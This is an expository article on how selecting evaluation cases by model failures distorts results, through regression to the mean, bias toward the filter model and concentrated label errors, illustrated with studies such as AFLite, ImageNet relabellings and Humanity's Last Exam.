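Suppose a developer takes the 180 failures from the example, adds a sentence with no effect to the prompt, and runs them again. About 90 now pass, and the developer reports that the new prompt repairs half of all failures. The developer misses the 90 new failures among the earlier passes because those prompts are not rerun. If the developer allows three attempts per case and counts any pass as a repair, the apparent repair rate rises to 64%.

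To measure the new prompt's effect, the developer should rerun the same 180 cases with the old prompt, allowing the same number of attempts, and subtract the old prompt's pass rate from the new prompt's. Regression to the mean affects both rates equally, so the subtraction removes it.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for programming agents in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* GPT-5.4-mini attempted 75 real bugs in Python projects six times each, and 181 of the 449 usable attempts failed. The agent then retried each failure from the original code under five conditions. In one, it received only the original prompt. The others added a transcript of the failed attempt, a lesson the model had written about it, a digest of the test results, or both the lesson and the digest.

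The plain retry fixed 54 of the 181 failures (29.8%), and the agent fixed 71 with the transcript. Without the plain retry for comparison, a reader might credit the transcript with all 71 fixes, even though the plain retry produced three quarters as many. All four kinds of memory did better than the plain retry, by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Memory may still help, since Ye and colleagues calculate that detecting effects below about 10 points would take more tasks. The failures differed much more than the conditions did, with 17 passing under all five conditions and 63 under none.

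Luan and colleagues found that two popular repair methods did worse than rerunning the system unchanged. With three attempts each, asking the system to reflect on its mistakes fixed 4.3% of failures and adding a critic fixed 3.7%, against 6.9% for unchanged reruns. Their own method, which replayed the recorded run up to a suspicious step and intervened there, fixed 20.2% in a single attempt.

An answer that passes on an unchanged rerun isn't always better than the one that failed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system never found the weather records. On a rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, with a note that it was relying on general historical patterns.

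One unchanged rerun may also not be enough. Xu and colleagues measured how often an untrained model would seem to gain the ability to solve new problems. Requiring two successes in 128 runs instead of one eliminated the seven false gains on the AIME problems. But over 110 comparisons of the same model with itself, the stricter rule still gave a false gain on 5.8% of the problems the model had not solved before.

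### How much of a measured change is real?

Regression to the mean rarely explains all of the collected failures. To estimate the rest, researchers can score the selected cases on runs that weren't used to select them, draw new cases, or run every case many times.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) used held-out runs to reanalyse SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them. Skills raised the average pass rate but seemed to lower it on some tasks. Zhang and Long grouped 7,554 public runs into 1,421 pairs of one agent configuration and one task. Each pair had at most three runs with skills and three without, so a single unlucky run could look like a loss of 33 points.

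Zhang and Long randomly set aside one run with skills and one without for each of the 1,202 pairs that had at least two runs per condition. They used the remaining runs to find the pairs in which skills appeared to do harm, then checked those pairs on the held-out runs. Across 2,000 random splits, an average of about 123 pairs showed an apparent loss. The loss averaged 56.2 points in the runs used for selection and 9.9 points in the held-out runs.

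The held-out loss has a 95% interval of 2.7 to 16.8 points, which excludes zero, so the apparent losses were not entirely noise. But the ratio of the held-out loss to the apparent loss doesn't tell us what share of the harm is real, because the selected pairs may have quite different true effects. A temporary fault that affected several runs in the same condition could also produce a loss that persists in the held-out runs. When Zhang and Long instead selected pairs in which the agent scored at least 80% without skills, an apparent loss of 16.1 points shrank to 0.5, with an interval that includes zero.

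The same noise made an obvious but useless rule look good. The rule was to withhold skills whenever an agent scored at least 80% without them. Replayed on the recorded runs, it scored 2.9 points higher than always loading skills. Zhang and Long then shuffled the labels "with skills" and "without skills" within each pair, which removes any true effect, and the gain rose to 4.5 points. On held-out runs, the gain was 0.1 points. For example, an agent that passes a task 70% of the time with or without skills will pass all three runs without skills 34% of the time. When that happens, the rule is credited with a perfect score instead of the expected 70%, which adds about 10 points on average for that task.

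Schröder's study is an example of testing improvement on old failures. Schröder trained Qwen3-4B in three rounds to predict what short Lua programs print. Each round started from the original model and used a larger collection of programs. The first exam had 889 programs, and the original model had got all of them wrong in four attempts when Schröder selected them. In the final test setup, the original model got 12 right. After one round of training, four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 right.

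Schröder then drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the original model's answers. On this exam, the first round raised average accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%, and the interval for the gain includes zero. Accuracy fell by 37.1 points on the programs that the original model had got right and rose by 3.8 points on those it had got wrong. Weighted by the size of each group, these changes almost cancel:

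0.083 × (−37.1) + 0.917 × 3.8 ≈ 0.4 points

Schröder's conclusion that the first round's gain on the old exam was largely due to selection may be too strong. If selection were the whole explanation, the gain should have been about 4 points, as it was for the previously wrong programs on the fresh exam, but it was about 12. The old exam used 25 program templates and the fresh one 78, so the training may have helped more with the older templates.

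Accuracy on the fresh exam rose to 13.8% after the second round and 16.7% after the third, and the intervals for both gains exclude zero. Retraining on the final data with different random seeds gave 16.9%.

Rerunning the original model unchanged would not have exposed the problem, because it gave exactly the same answers each time in this setup. The variation came from training. One retrained version got 87 programs right that its counterpart got wrong, and 57 wrong that its counterpart got right. That difference was large enough to pass the study's own test for improvement (p = 0.0077), although the training data were identical. Exposing this kind of variation in a deterministic setup requires a change that should make no difference, such as a new training seed.

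Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran every case many times. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error:

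RCI = (a₂ − a₁) / S

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, and S is the standard error of their difference, estimated from how consistently each model answered. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Whether accuracy on a question rose or fell from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 depended heavily on where it started. Of 454 questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none deteriorated. Of 187 that it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 deteriorated and none improved. A developer who tested Llama 3.1 only on its predecessor's usual failures would have seen only improvement, while overall accuracy rose by just 1.6 points. This pattern arises partly because accuracy that starts near zero has little room to fall.

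Cacioli offers two kinds of evidence that some of the changes were real. One compares the number of changes with the number that appear when the version labels are shuffled. For Qwen, the 306 improvements slightly exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, which was 299, but the 254 deteriorations did not. The Llama result is unclear because Cacioli reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, both above the threshold of 229, but the percentages for the full benchmark correspond to only 220 and 206, both below it. The index is also lenient for questions of medium difficulty. It counts a change of 0.2 as reliable for Llama, but when accuracy is near 50%, sampling noise alone gives the change a standard error of about 0.22.

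The results by subject are more convincing. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at economics, law and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. Nobody chose the subjects by their results, so regression to the mean can't easily explain why the two models declined in different ones. The changes on individual questions were also often too large to be sampling noise. Among the Qwen questions that reliably changed, the median change was nine answers out of ten.

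For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared the versions using a single greedy run of each. This comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten samples. It missed 179 of the 425 questions that reliably changed.

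## Do the failures belong to the model that was used to find them?

The failures are partly specific to the model used to find them. Questions that one model fails are usually harder than average for other models too, but they are hardest for the model used to select them. Selecting questions this way therefore lowers that model's score more than other models' scores, so a ranking based on those questions can put the models in the wrong order.

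### How a screen reorders a ranking

In a hypothetical example, two models, A and B, each answer 80% of the same 1,000 questions correctly. Each model fails 200 questions, and 100 of these failures are shared. A weaker model, C, fails 300 questions, including 120 of A's failures and 120 of B's.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on A's failures | Accuracy on B's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
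| A | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 40% |

When A is the filter model, B scores far higher than A although the two are equally accurate, and C also scores higher than A despite being ten points worse on the full pool. When B is the filter model, A scores far higher than B.

B's accuracy on A's failures depends only on how many of them B shares:

P(B passes | A fails) = 1 − P(A and B both fail) / P(A fails)

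If the two models' errors were independent, B would score 80% on A's failures, the same as on the full pool. If both models failed exactly the same questions, B would score 0%. B scores 50% in the example, so A's failures are much harder for B than the average question, but still much easier for B than for A. The survivors can therefore be hard for other models and still not allow a fair comparison with the filter model.

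Models that resemble the filter model share some of its penalty. If a model D from the same family as A were also 80% accurate on the full pool and shared 160 of A's 200 failures, it would score 20% on those 200, half the score of the weaker C.

If 70% of A's failures recurred in a second run, regression to the mean would raise its score to 30%. That would narrow the gap between A and the other two models, but A would still score lowest because its new errors match its earlier errors better than B's or C's do.

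### AFLite and its 18 filter models

Filtering became attractive when language models began to exceed human scores on standard benchmarks, which left little room to measure further progress. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filter model matters. They used AFLite, an algorithm from 2020 that removes examples with easily predictable answers. It doesn't look at the filter model's own answers. Instead, it checks whether very simple classifiers can work out the answer from the filter model's representation of an example, which is a list of numbers that the model computes from the text. Phang and colleagues' version has five steps:

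1. Fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the training data, then use it to compute a representation of every training and test example.
2. Split the training examples at random, train a simple classifier on one part, and let it predict the labels of the other part and of all the test examples. Do this for many random splits.
3. For each example, calculate the share of these predictions that match its label.
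4. Remove every test example whose share reaches a set threshold. Remove the most predictable training examples above the threshold as well, up to a fixed number.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, until a round finds too few predictable training examples or the training set has shrunk to its target size.

The main change from the original algorithm is that the classifiers never train on the test examples. Step 4 doesn't limit how many test examples can be removed at once, so the first round usually removed more than half of them.

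Phang and colleagues ran the procedure with 18 filter models, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on four datasets. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers also fine-tuned each of the 18 models separately on the full training data and tested it on all the filtered sets.

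Stronger filter models generally produced test sets that were harder for all the models tested. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. Guessing would give about 33%. But the ranking of the models changed with the filter model, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

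Some of this instability is probably noise, because once all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. But noise should move models up as well as down, and when the filter model and the tested model started from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always fell several places and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking. The two models were fine-tuned separately, so the drop came from what they had in common, as it did for D in the example.

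The surviving examples also had less clear labels than the full test set. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and at least three had to agree. The stronger the filter model, the less the annotators agreed on the survivors, whereas agreement was consistently high on the examples removed in the first round. Model comparisons on the filtered sets therefore depend heavily on examples that annotators disagreed about. Some of these may be mislabelled, but others are ambiguous or difficult. Phang and colleagues argue that accuracy against a majority label is a poor way to score such examples, and suggest testing whether models can predict how human opinion divides.

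There were similar signs in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote new examples until a model failed. The target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. On the examples from those later rounds, most of the 18 models scored at chance level, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A model can consistently score below chance only if the examples favour its preferred wrong answers, as examples written to make that model fail would. The evidence is weaker than for AFLite because only two of the 18 models had been targets for this kind of dataset.

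### A legal exam filtered with one model

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) examines a different kind of failure, where a multiple-choice item can be answered without its question. A model may do this by recognising the one option that sounds like real law. Ovcharov tried to remove such items from a bank of 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine had published for testing candidate judges.

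The filter model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each item eight times, with only the options shown, in a random order each time. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas guessing would produce about 0.2 such items. Ovcharov rejected any item that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. Each model then answered these items once, with the question hidden and the options in their published order. Haiku scored 20.4%, and GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

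Raw scores of this kind can mislead, because models often favour one position in the list. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the survivors. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would score from its habit alone:

expected score = Σ_j q_j g_j

Here q_j is the share of the model's answers in position j, and g_j is the share of correct answers in that position. The table shows how far some models exceeded this expectation.

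| Model | Score on survivors | Excess over position habit, in points | Score on rejected items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter) | 20.4% | −4.3 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | +1.5 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | −0.3 | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | +0.5 | 33.7% |

Ovcharov also ran a check that doesn't require estimating a model's position habit, placing the correct option for 400 of the survivors in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the options' content, its four accuracies must sum to 1, whichever position it prefers. They summed to 2.01 for GPT-5.6 and 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6, but only 1.09 for Amazon's Nova Pro, which was not clearly different from chance. In later runs on the survivors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also scored higher than their position habits would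 predict, by 24.0 and 10.5 points, so the problem wasn't specific to one company's models.

The screen did find faulty items. Eleven of the twelve other models in the main comparison scored between 51.8% and 78.9% on the items it rejected, without seeing the questions. Stronger models can usually guess the items that a weak model can guess, but they may also guess some that it can't. Ovcharov conjectures, based on a small number of models, that every filter built with today's models will have the same weakness against later ones.

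Haiku's below-chance score is another sign of selection, because the screen kept the items on which its top choice was wrong. Scores also fell more from the rejected items to the kept ones for models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models but fell to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The penalty was much less specific to Haiku when the models could read the questions. Haiku then answered 80.5% of a sample of rejected items correctly, and 57.5% of a sample of surviving items. Three other models had drops larger than Haiku's 23 points. The screen had selected items based on guesses made without the question, so it affected ordinary exam performance only indirectly.

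The penalty did not depend on one provider's machines either. When Ovcharov ran Haiku through Anthropic's own service instead of Amazon's, it chose a different letter on 5.3% of the surviving questions, but its overall score hardly changed, at 20.6%.

Memorisation is another possible explanation, since the questions and answers had been public since July 2024. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it, which they could hardly do from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sometimes succeeded, but they guessed the answers to those items no better than the rest. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ended before the questions were published, scored only 1.2 points above what its preference for certain answer positions would give. But GPT-4o is also a weaker model, so its low score doesn't rule memorisation in or out.

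The study covers one exam and one filter model. It also depends on answer options that make sense by themselves. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on LEXam without seeing the questions. LEXam is a set of Swiss law exams whose options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii".

### Does difficulty carry over to other models?

In *CaTS-Bench*, Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues (2025) selected hard questions about time series, such as matching a series of numbers to its description, by discarding those that Qwen 2.5 Omni answered correctly. To check the result, they gave five other models the remaining questions and a random 600 of the discarded ones.

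| Model | Qwen's successes | Qwen's failures | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 2.5 | 72% | 43% | 29 |
| Idefics 2 | 65% | 46% | 19 |
| Phi-4 | 61% | 46% | 15 |
| Llama-3.2 | 54% | 49% | 5 |
| SmolVLM | 53% | 48% | 5 |

All five models did worse on Qwen's failures, so the difficulty carried over. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the questions are "broadly harder, not uniquely harder for Qwen". The comparison supports "broadly harder", but it can't measure any extra difficulty for Qwen, because Qwen is missing from the table and would have scored 0% on its own failures when the researchers selected them.

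The order of the models also almost reverses. InternVL 2.5 is first on the easy questions and last on the hard ones, where Llama-3.2 leads. The hard scores lie within six points of each other, so some of the reversal may be noise. A model that mostly guesses would also lose little on the hard questions, because its errors depend little on difficulty. Only 7,000 of the 38,400 questions in the full collection are hard, so about 82% are easy. If the models' scores held across the full collection, the five would rank in the same order overall as on the easy questions, and a benchmark made only of the hard questions would put the best of them last.

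Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, replaced the filter model instead. In their system, gpt-oss-120b writes questions that require an agent to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation. The model then attempts the questions, first from memory and then with a browser and other tools, and the system discards those the model solves too often. Lee and colleagues also filtered the same questions with Llama 4 Maverick. Of the 113 questions that passed the gpt-oss-120b filter, 89 (78.8%) also passed the second filter.

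The agreement looks weaker as a share of Llama's 193 survivors, only 46% of which were also among gpt-oss-120b's. The Jaccard index of the two sets is 0.41. Filtering with Llama would produce a larger benchmark, and most of its questions would not be in the one filtered with gpt-oss-120b.

Two baselines would make the 78.8% easier to interpret. The first is Llama's failure rate on all the candidate questions. If it were 75%, a random selection of them would survive almost as often. The second is the share of gpt-oss-120b's survivors that would survive a second pass through the same model. If it were only 85%, Llama's agreement would be close to the highest anyone could expect. Invalid questions also raise the figure, since both filter models are likely to fail them. Human reviewers found faults in 24% of the 354 questions in the main set.

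Lee and colleagues also report that the reference answers to all 89 shared questions are identical under both filters. That result provides no information about the choice of filter model, because the system computes the answers before filtering, and the researchers kept that part of the process fixed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for selection effects on whole families of models in *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese benchmark that tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests. The benchmark keeps a request only if at least two of five filter models refuse it. It therefore selects successes by those models rather than failures, which could give them and other models in their families an unfair advantage.

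Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filter families with three from other families. On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the 15 models averaged about 7.3 and the other three 6.17. The difference was not significant in a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups (p = 0.30), but with only three models in one group, the test could easily miss a real advantage. The paper's bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, which just excludes zero and allows for a large effect.

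Average scores varied widely by family. Claude models averaged 8.81 and GPT models 8.75, while Qwen (6.27), Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) were close to the outside group or below it. Liu and colleagues attribute the high scores to Claude's and GPT's stronger safety training. They also note that Claude Sonnet 4, the only exact filter model among those tested, scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.1. These results are evidence against a large advantage for every filter family, but they don't separate the effect of the filter from real differences between models. Testing the same models on the discarded requests would help separate the two. If the filter gave its own families an advantage, their lead over the outside models should be larger on the requests it kept than on those it discarded.

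### Whose failures should train a detector?

A hallucination detector predicts whether a model's answer is false. It can be trained on that model's own false answers or on false answers collected elsewhere. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches for false answers to questions that a model normally gets right.

They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of general-knowledge questions. For each model, they found the questions it answered correctly in all six attempts. They then changed the prompt, for example by adding wrong answers to other questions, and collected the cases in which the model now answered incorrectly. This happened on 4% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt.

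The resulting failure sets had little in common. Among questions that both models in a pair knew, the Jaccard index was between 0.1 and 0.36. Two models that each failed 10% of the questions independently would have an index of about 0.05, so the models probably shared some weaknesses. The same model also failed on different questions when the prompt changed, which suggests that the small overlap between models was partly due to prompt sensitivity.

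Simhi and colleagues trained simple detectors on each model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained one version on the model's own failures and correct answers, and the other on a generic set in which each question appeared once with its correct answer and once with a plausible false answer written by a language model. When tested on the model's own answers, the model-specific detector was more accurate for all three models.

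It could also often predict a false answer before the model had written one, when trained on the model's internal states at the end of the question. The generic detector, which was trained on completed answers, did no better than chance on this task, and sometimes worse.

These results support collecting failures from the model that the detector will monitor, but they don't show that another model's failures would be useless. The false answers in the generic set were invented, so the experiment did not test real failures from a different model. The model-specific detector also had an advantage because its training cases were collected in the same way as the test cases.

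A small overlap between failure sets doesn't rule out a common signal either. In another test, Simhi and colleagues trained a detector on failures from one type of prompt and tested it on failures from another. At the one layer of the models where this was measured, the detector was on average only about five points less accurate than one trained on the same type of prompt as the test.

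## How many of the collected failures are wrong labels?

Wrong labels make up between a tenth and two thirds of the failures in the image collections that researchers have checked, and the share usually grows as the screen gets stricter. A label is the reference answer for a case, so if an annotator labelled a photograph of a wolf as a husky, a model that answers "wolf" is marked wrong.

Rerunning the model doesn't expose such cases, because a good model will fail a mislabelled case almost every time.

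### Why strict screens concentrate wrong labels

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong reference answer. Each filter model fails 20% of the correctly labelled questions. On the mislabelled ones it happens to give the same wrong answer as the reference 5% of the time, so it fails the other 95%. If the models' errors are independent, these are the expected survivors:

| Filter models that must all fail | Correctly labelled survivors | Mislabelled survivors | Share mislabelled |
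|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 | 190 | 48 | 20% |
| 2 | 38 | 45 | 54% |
| 3 | 8 | 43 | 85% |

Each extra model removes four fifths of the remaining correctly labelled questions but only a twentieth of the mislabelled ones. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a real screen removes correctly labelled questions more slowly than this.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses the effect as

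θ = πc / f

- π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool.
- c is the share of the mislabelled cases that survive the screen.
- f is the share of all cases that survive.
- θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors.

In the example with two filter models, Bayes' rule gives θ = 0.05 × 0.9025 / 0.083 = 0.54. The difference θ − π is the selection gap for the property "has a wrong label". A screen raises the share of wrong labels whenever mislabelled cases survive it more often than the average case (c > f).

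### Guo's count on ImageNet

To measure θ, a researcher needs a pool whose wrong labels are already known. ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs is suitable because two teams have relabelled it. For ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. Guo counted the original label as wrong if no boxed object matched it, and set aside the 2% of images with an uncertain annotation. For ReaL, the older relabelling, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed.

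Guo ran 103 public image classifiers on the photographs. Of these, 67 were trained on ImageNet's own labels, and 66 of those served as the main filter models. Another 22 were image–text models, which match pictures to descriptions without special training on ImageNet. The remaining 14 were trained on very large image collections before being trained on ImageNet's classes. The table shows screens built from the first group, with ReImageNet as the ground truth.

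| An image survives if | Share of images that survive | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 classifier fails | 24% | 28% |
| At least 40 of 66 classifiers fail | 15% | 38% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail | 11% | 42% |
| All 66 fail | 4% | 61% |

The strictest screen kept 1,892 images. Of these, 1,833 had a definite annotation, which is 3.75% of all the images with one. Solving the formula for c gives

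c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

So about 21% of the mislabelled images survive. The share of correctly labelled images that survive is (1 − θ)f / (1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.0375 / 0.889, or about 1.6%. An image drops out as soon as one of 66 classifiers gives its original label, and this removes most of the mislabelled images too. They make up most of the survivors only because the screen removes more than 98% of the correctly labelled images.

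Only 11% of the surviving images are correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no classifier got right, which is what a benchmark builder would want. Another 61% have a wrong label, and 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named one of the others. The failures were also very stable. On eight new random crops of each surviving image, the classifiers gave the original label only 0.7% of the time.

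Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the original label, which is a common way to look for label errors. In an equally large group from the bottom of this ranking, 58% of the images were wrongly labeled, and 77% were also in the group selected by the strict failure screen. A strict failure screen thus selects mostly the same images as a label-error detector, but the benchmark builder keeps them.

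The exact percentages depend on which relabelling we trust. For 14% of the images, the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right. ReImageNet marks 5,410 labels as wrong and ReaL marks 7,456, but only 3,008 are marked wrong by both (a Jaccard index of 0.31). This overlap is low enough that we should be cautious about any individual label marked wrong. Both relabellings still show the increase, however. Under ReaL, the share of wrong labels rises from 15.7% among all images to 69% among those that every classifier fails.

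### Does the pattern hold for other screens?

Guo fitted a curve to the results from the first group of classifiers. It assumes that c follows a power law in f, log c = a + β log f, which turns the formula into

θ = π eᵃ f^(β−1)

For screens that require more models to fail, the fit gave a = 0.389 and β = 0.581. Halving the share of images that survive therefore multiplies the share of wrong labels among them by 2^(1−β), or 1.34. The factor was 1.49 when Guo instead required one model to fail on more random crops of each image. The curve is inaccurate for very loose screens, since at f = 1, where every image survives, it gives 16% wrong labels instead of the true 11.1%.

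Guo then used the curve to predict the results for screens built from the other two groups of classifiers. The average error was 2.4 percentage points for each group, compared with 6.9 and 6.3 points under the simpler assumption that c is constant within each type of screen. The curve therefore carries over to new models. But these screens used the same photographs and relabelling as the fit, so they don't test whether it carries over to new images.

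For further tests, Guo applied the selection rules of three published benchmarks to ImageNet's validation photographs. ImageNet-D consists of computer-generated pictures that four models fail. ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP, an image–text model, fails in all 324 zoomed crops, and ImageNet-A contains web photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers fail. Guo also used another human relabelling to build three screens on ImageNet-v2, the second test set that Engstrom and colleagues examined.

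| Screen | Survivors | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's rule | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-v2, one ResNet-50 fails | 36.8% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| ImageNet-v2, at least 50 of 66 fail | 20.6% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
| ImageNet-v2, all 66 fail | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

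The prediction for ImageNet-A's rule may have missed by so much because that benchmark has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its screen lets the classifier choose only among those. This prevents many ordinary confusions, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another that isn't on the list, so fewer images survive. But it prevents them about equally often for correctly and wrongly labelled images. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images survived and 28% of those had a wrong label, within 4 points of the prediction. A low survival rate therefore doesn't always mean that a screen strongly favours wrongly labelled images.

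The curve underestimated the share of wrong labels in the two stricter screens on ImageNet-v2. It also underestimated this share on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where only 0.8% of the labels are wrong. The strictest screens built from the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. These classifiers almost never misclassify a correctly labelled image, so wrong labels account for much of what they fail on. Among Guo's 66 ImageNet classifiers, wrong labels made up 18% of the mistakes of AlexNet, an early network, and 42% of the mistakes of the most accurate one. As models improve, wrong labels will make up a larger share of their failures unless someone corrects the labels.

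In a test of six models that answer questions about pictures, Guo counted the official answers that fewer than half of ten annotators had given. These disputed answers made up 19% of all official answers in the pool and 66% of those to questions that all six models failed. A disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong. AFLite also tends to select examples that annotators disagreed about.

The study is recent, and Guo has not yet released the code or data. But the basic effect doesn't depend on the fitted curve, and anyone with the two relabellings and a few public classifiers could check it.

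### What the released benchmarks contain

Applying a benchmark's rule to ImageNet doesn't tell us how many wrong labels the benchmark has, because the benchmark contains different images and its builders may have cleaned them. Guo therefore also examined ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard directly.

For ImageNet-A, a volunteer labelled 200 images without seeing any model's answers, and reached a decision on 140. Of these, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5 to 16%). That is no higher than ImageNet's 11.1%, and the interval includes ImageNet's 6.5% for the same 200 classes, so this sample doesn't show that wrong labels are more common in the released benchmark than in ImageNet. After the screen, people selected clear photographs of single objects, which probably removed many errors. Wrong labels could still be moderately more common in ImageNet-A, because the volunteer missed 4 of 14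 known errors in a check, and the rate across all 200 images could be anywhere from 7 to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 undecided images have wrong labels.

Wrong labels are much more common in ImageNet-Hard. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched 5,464 of them to photographs with a definite ReImageNet annotation. For 32% of those matched images, none of the benchmark's accepted answers was correct. The builders had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. They estimated, from a manual inspection they did not describe, that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty.

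How much scores rise after the answers are corrected depends on the correction method. Guo first added the correct classes to the accepted answers and kept the original ones, which raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. This method cannot lower scores, because a model still gets credit for repeating a wrong label. Guo then accepted only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found, using the 4,767 images with at least one such class. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain of 1.0 point with an interval that includes zero (−0.2 to 2.2).

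The gain is small because two large changes nearly cancel out. Relabelling turned 26% of the model's former errors into successes, and it turned 13% of its former successes into errors because the class the model had given wasn't in the picture. On the 697 images without any ImageNet class, the model gave an answer accepted under the original labels 50.8% of the time. It may have learned the habits of ImageNet's annotators from the training labels, or the relabelling may have missed some objects.

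The corrections changed the rankings little. With the stricter correction, no model in the top ten moved more than two places. CLIP, the model used to select the cases, had ranked last of the 103 models on the ImageNet half and rose only to 101st when Guo added the correct classes. Wrong labels therefore explain very little of the penalty CLIP takes for having selected the cases.

### The case of Humanity's Last Exam

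*Humanity's Last Exam* is probably the best-known benchmark built with a failure screen, and several groups have audited its answers. Contributors wrote each question with a reference answer and an explanation. Phan and colleagues then tested the question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. A short-answer question passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

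The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the peer-reviewed account by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. Contributors had good reason to find questions that models failed, because the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for any accepted question.

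The models used to filter the questions still scored above zero on the finished exam. GPT-4o got 2.7% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' output and to guessing. This is regression to the mean. The multiple-choice rule had also let in some questions that one model could already answer. They left these questions in, and warn that small changes in scores near zero are not good evidence of progress.

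Scores have since risen far above that level. On 24 November 2026, the top two scores on the public leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' exam were 54.8% (plus or minus 1.9 points) and 46.5%.

Human reviewers were supposed to catch wrong answers, but they did not have to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, published its own check of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The check covered 321 text-only questions and combined an AI literature-search agent with independent experts, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. The literature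 supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

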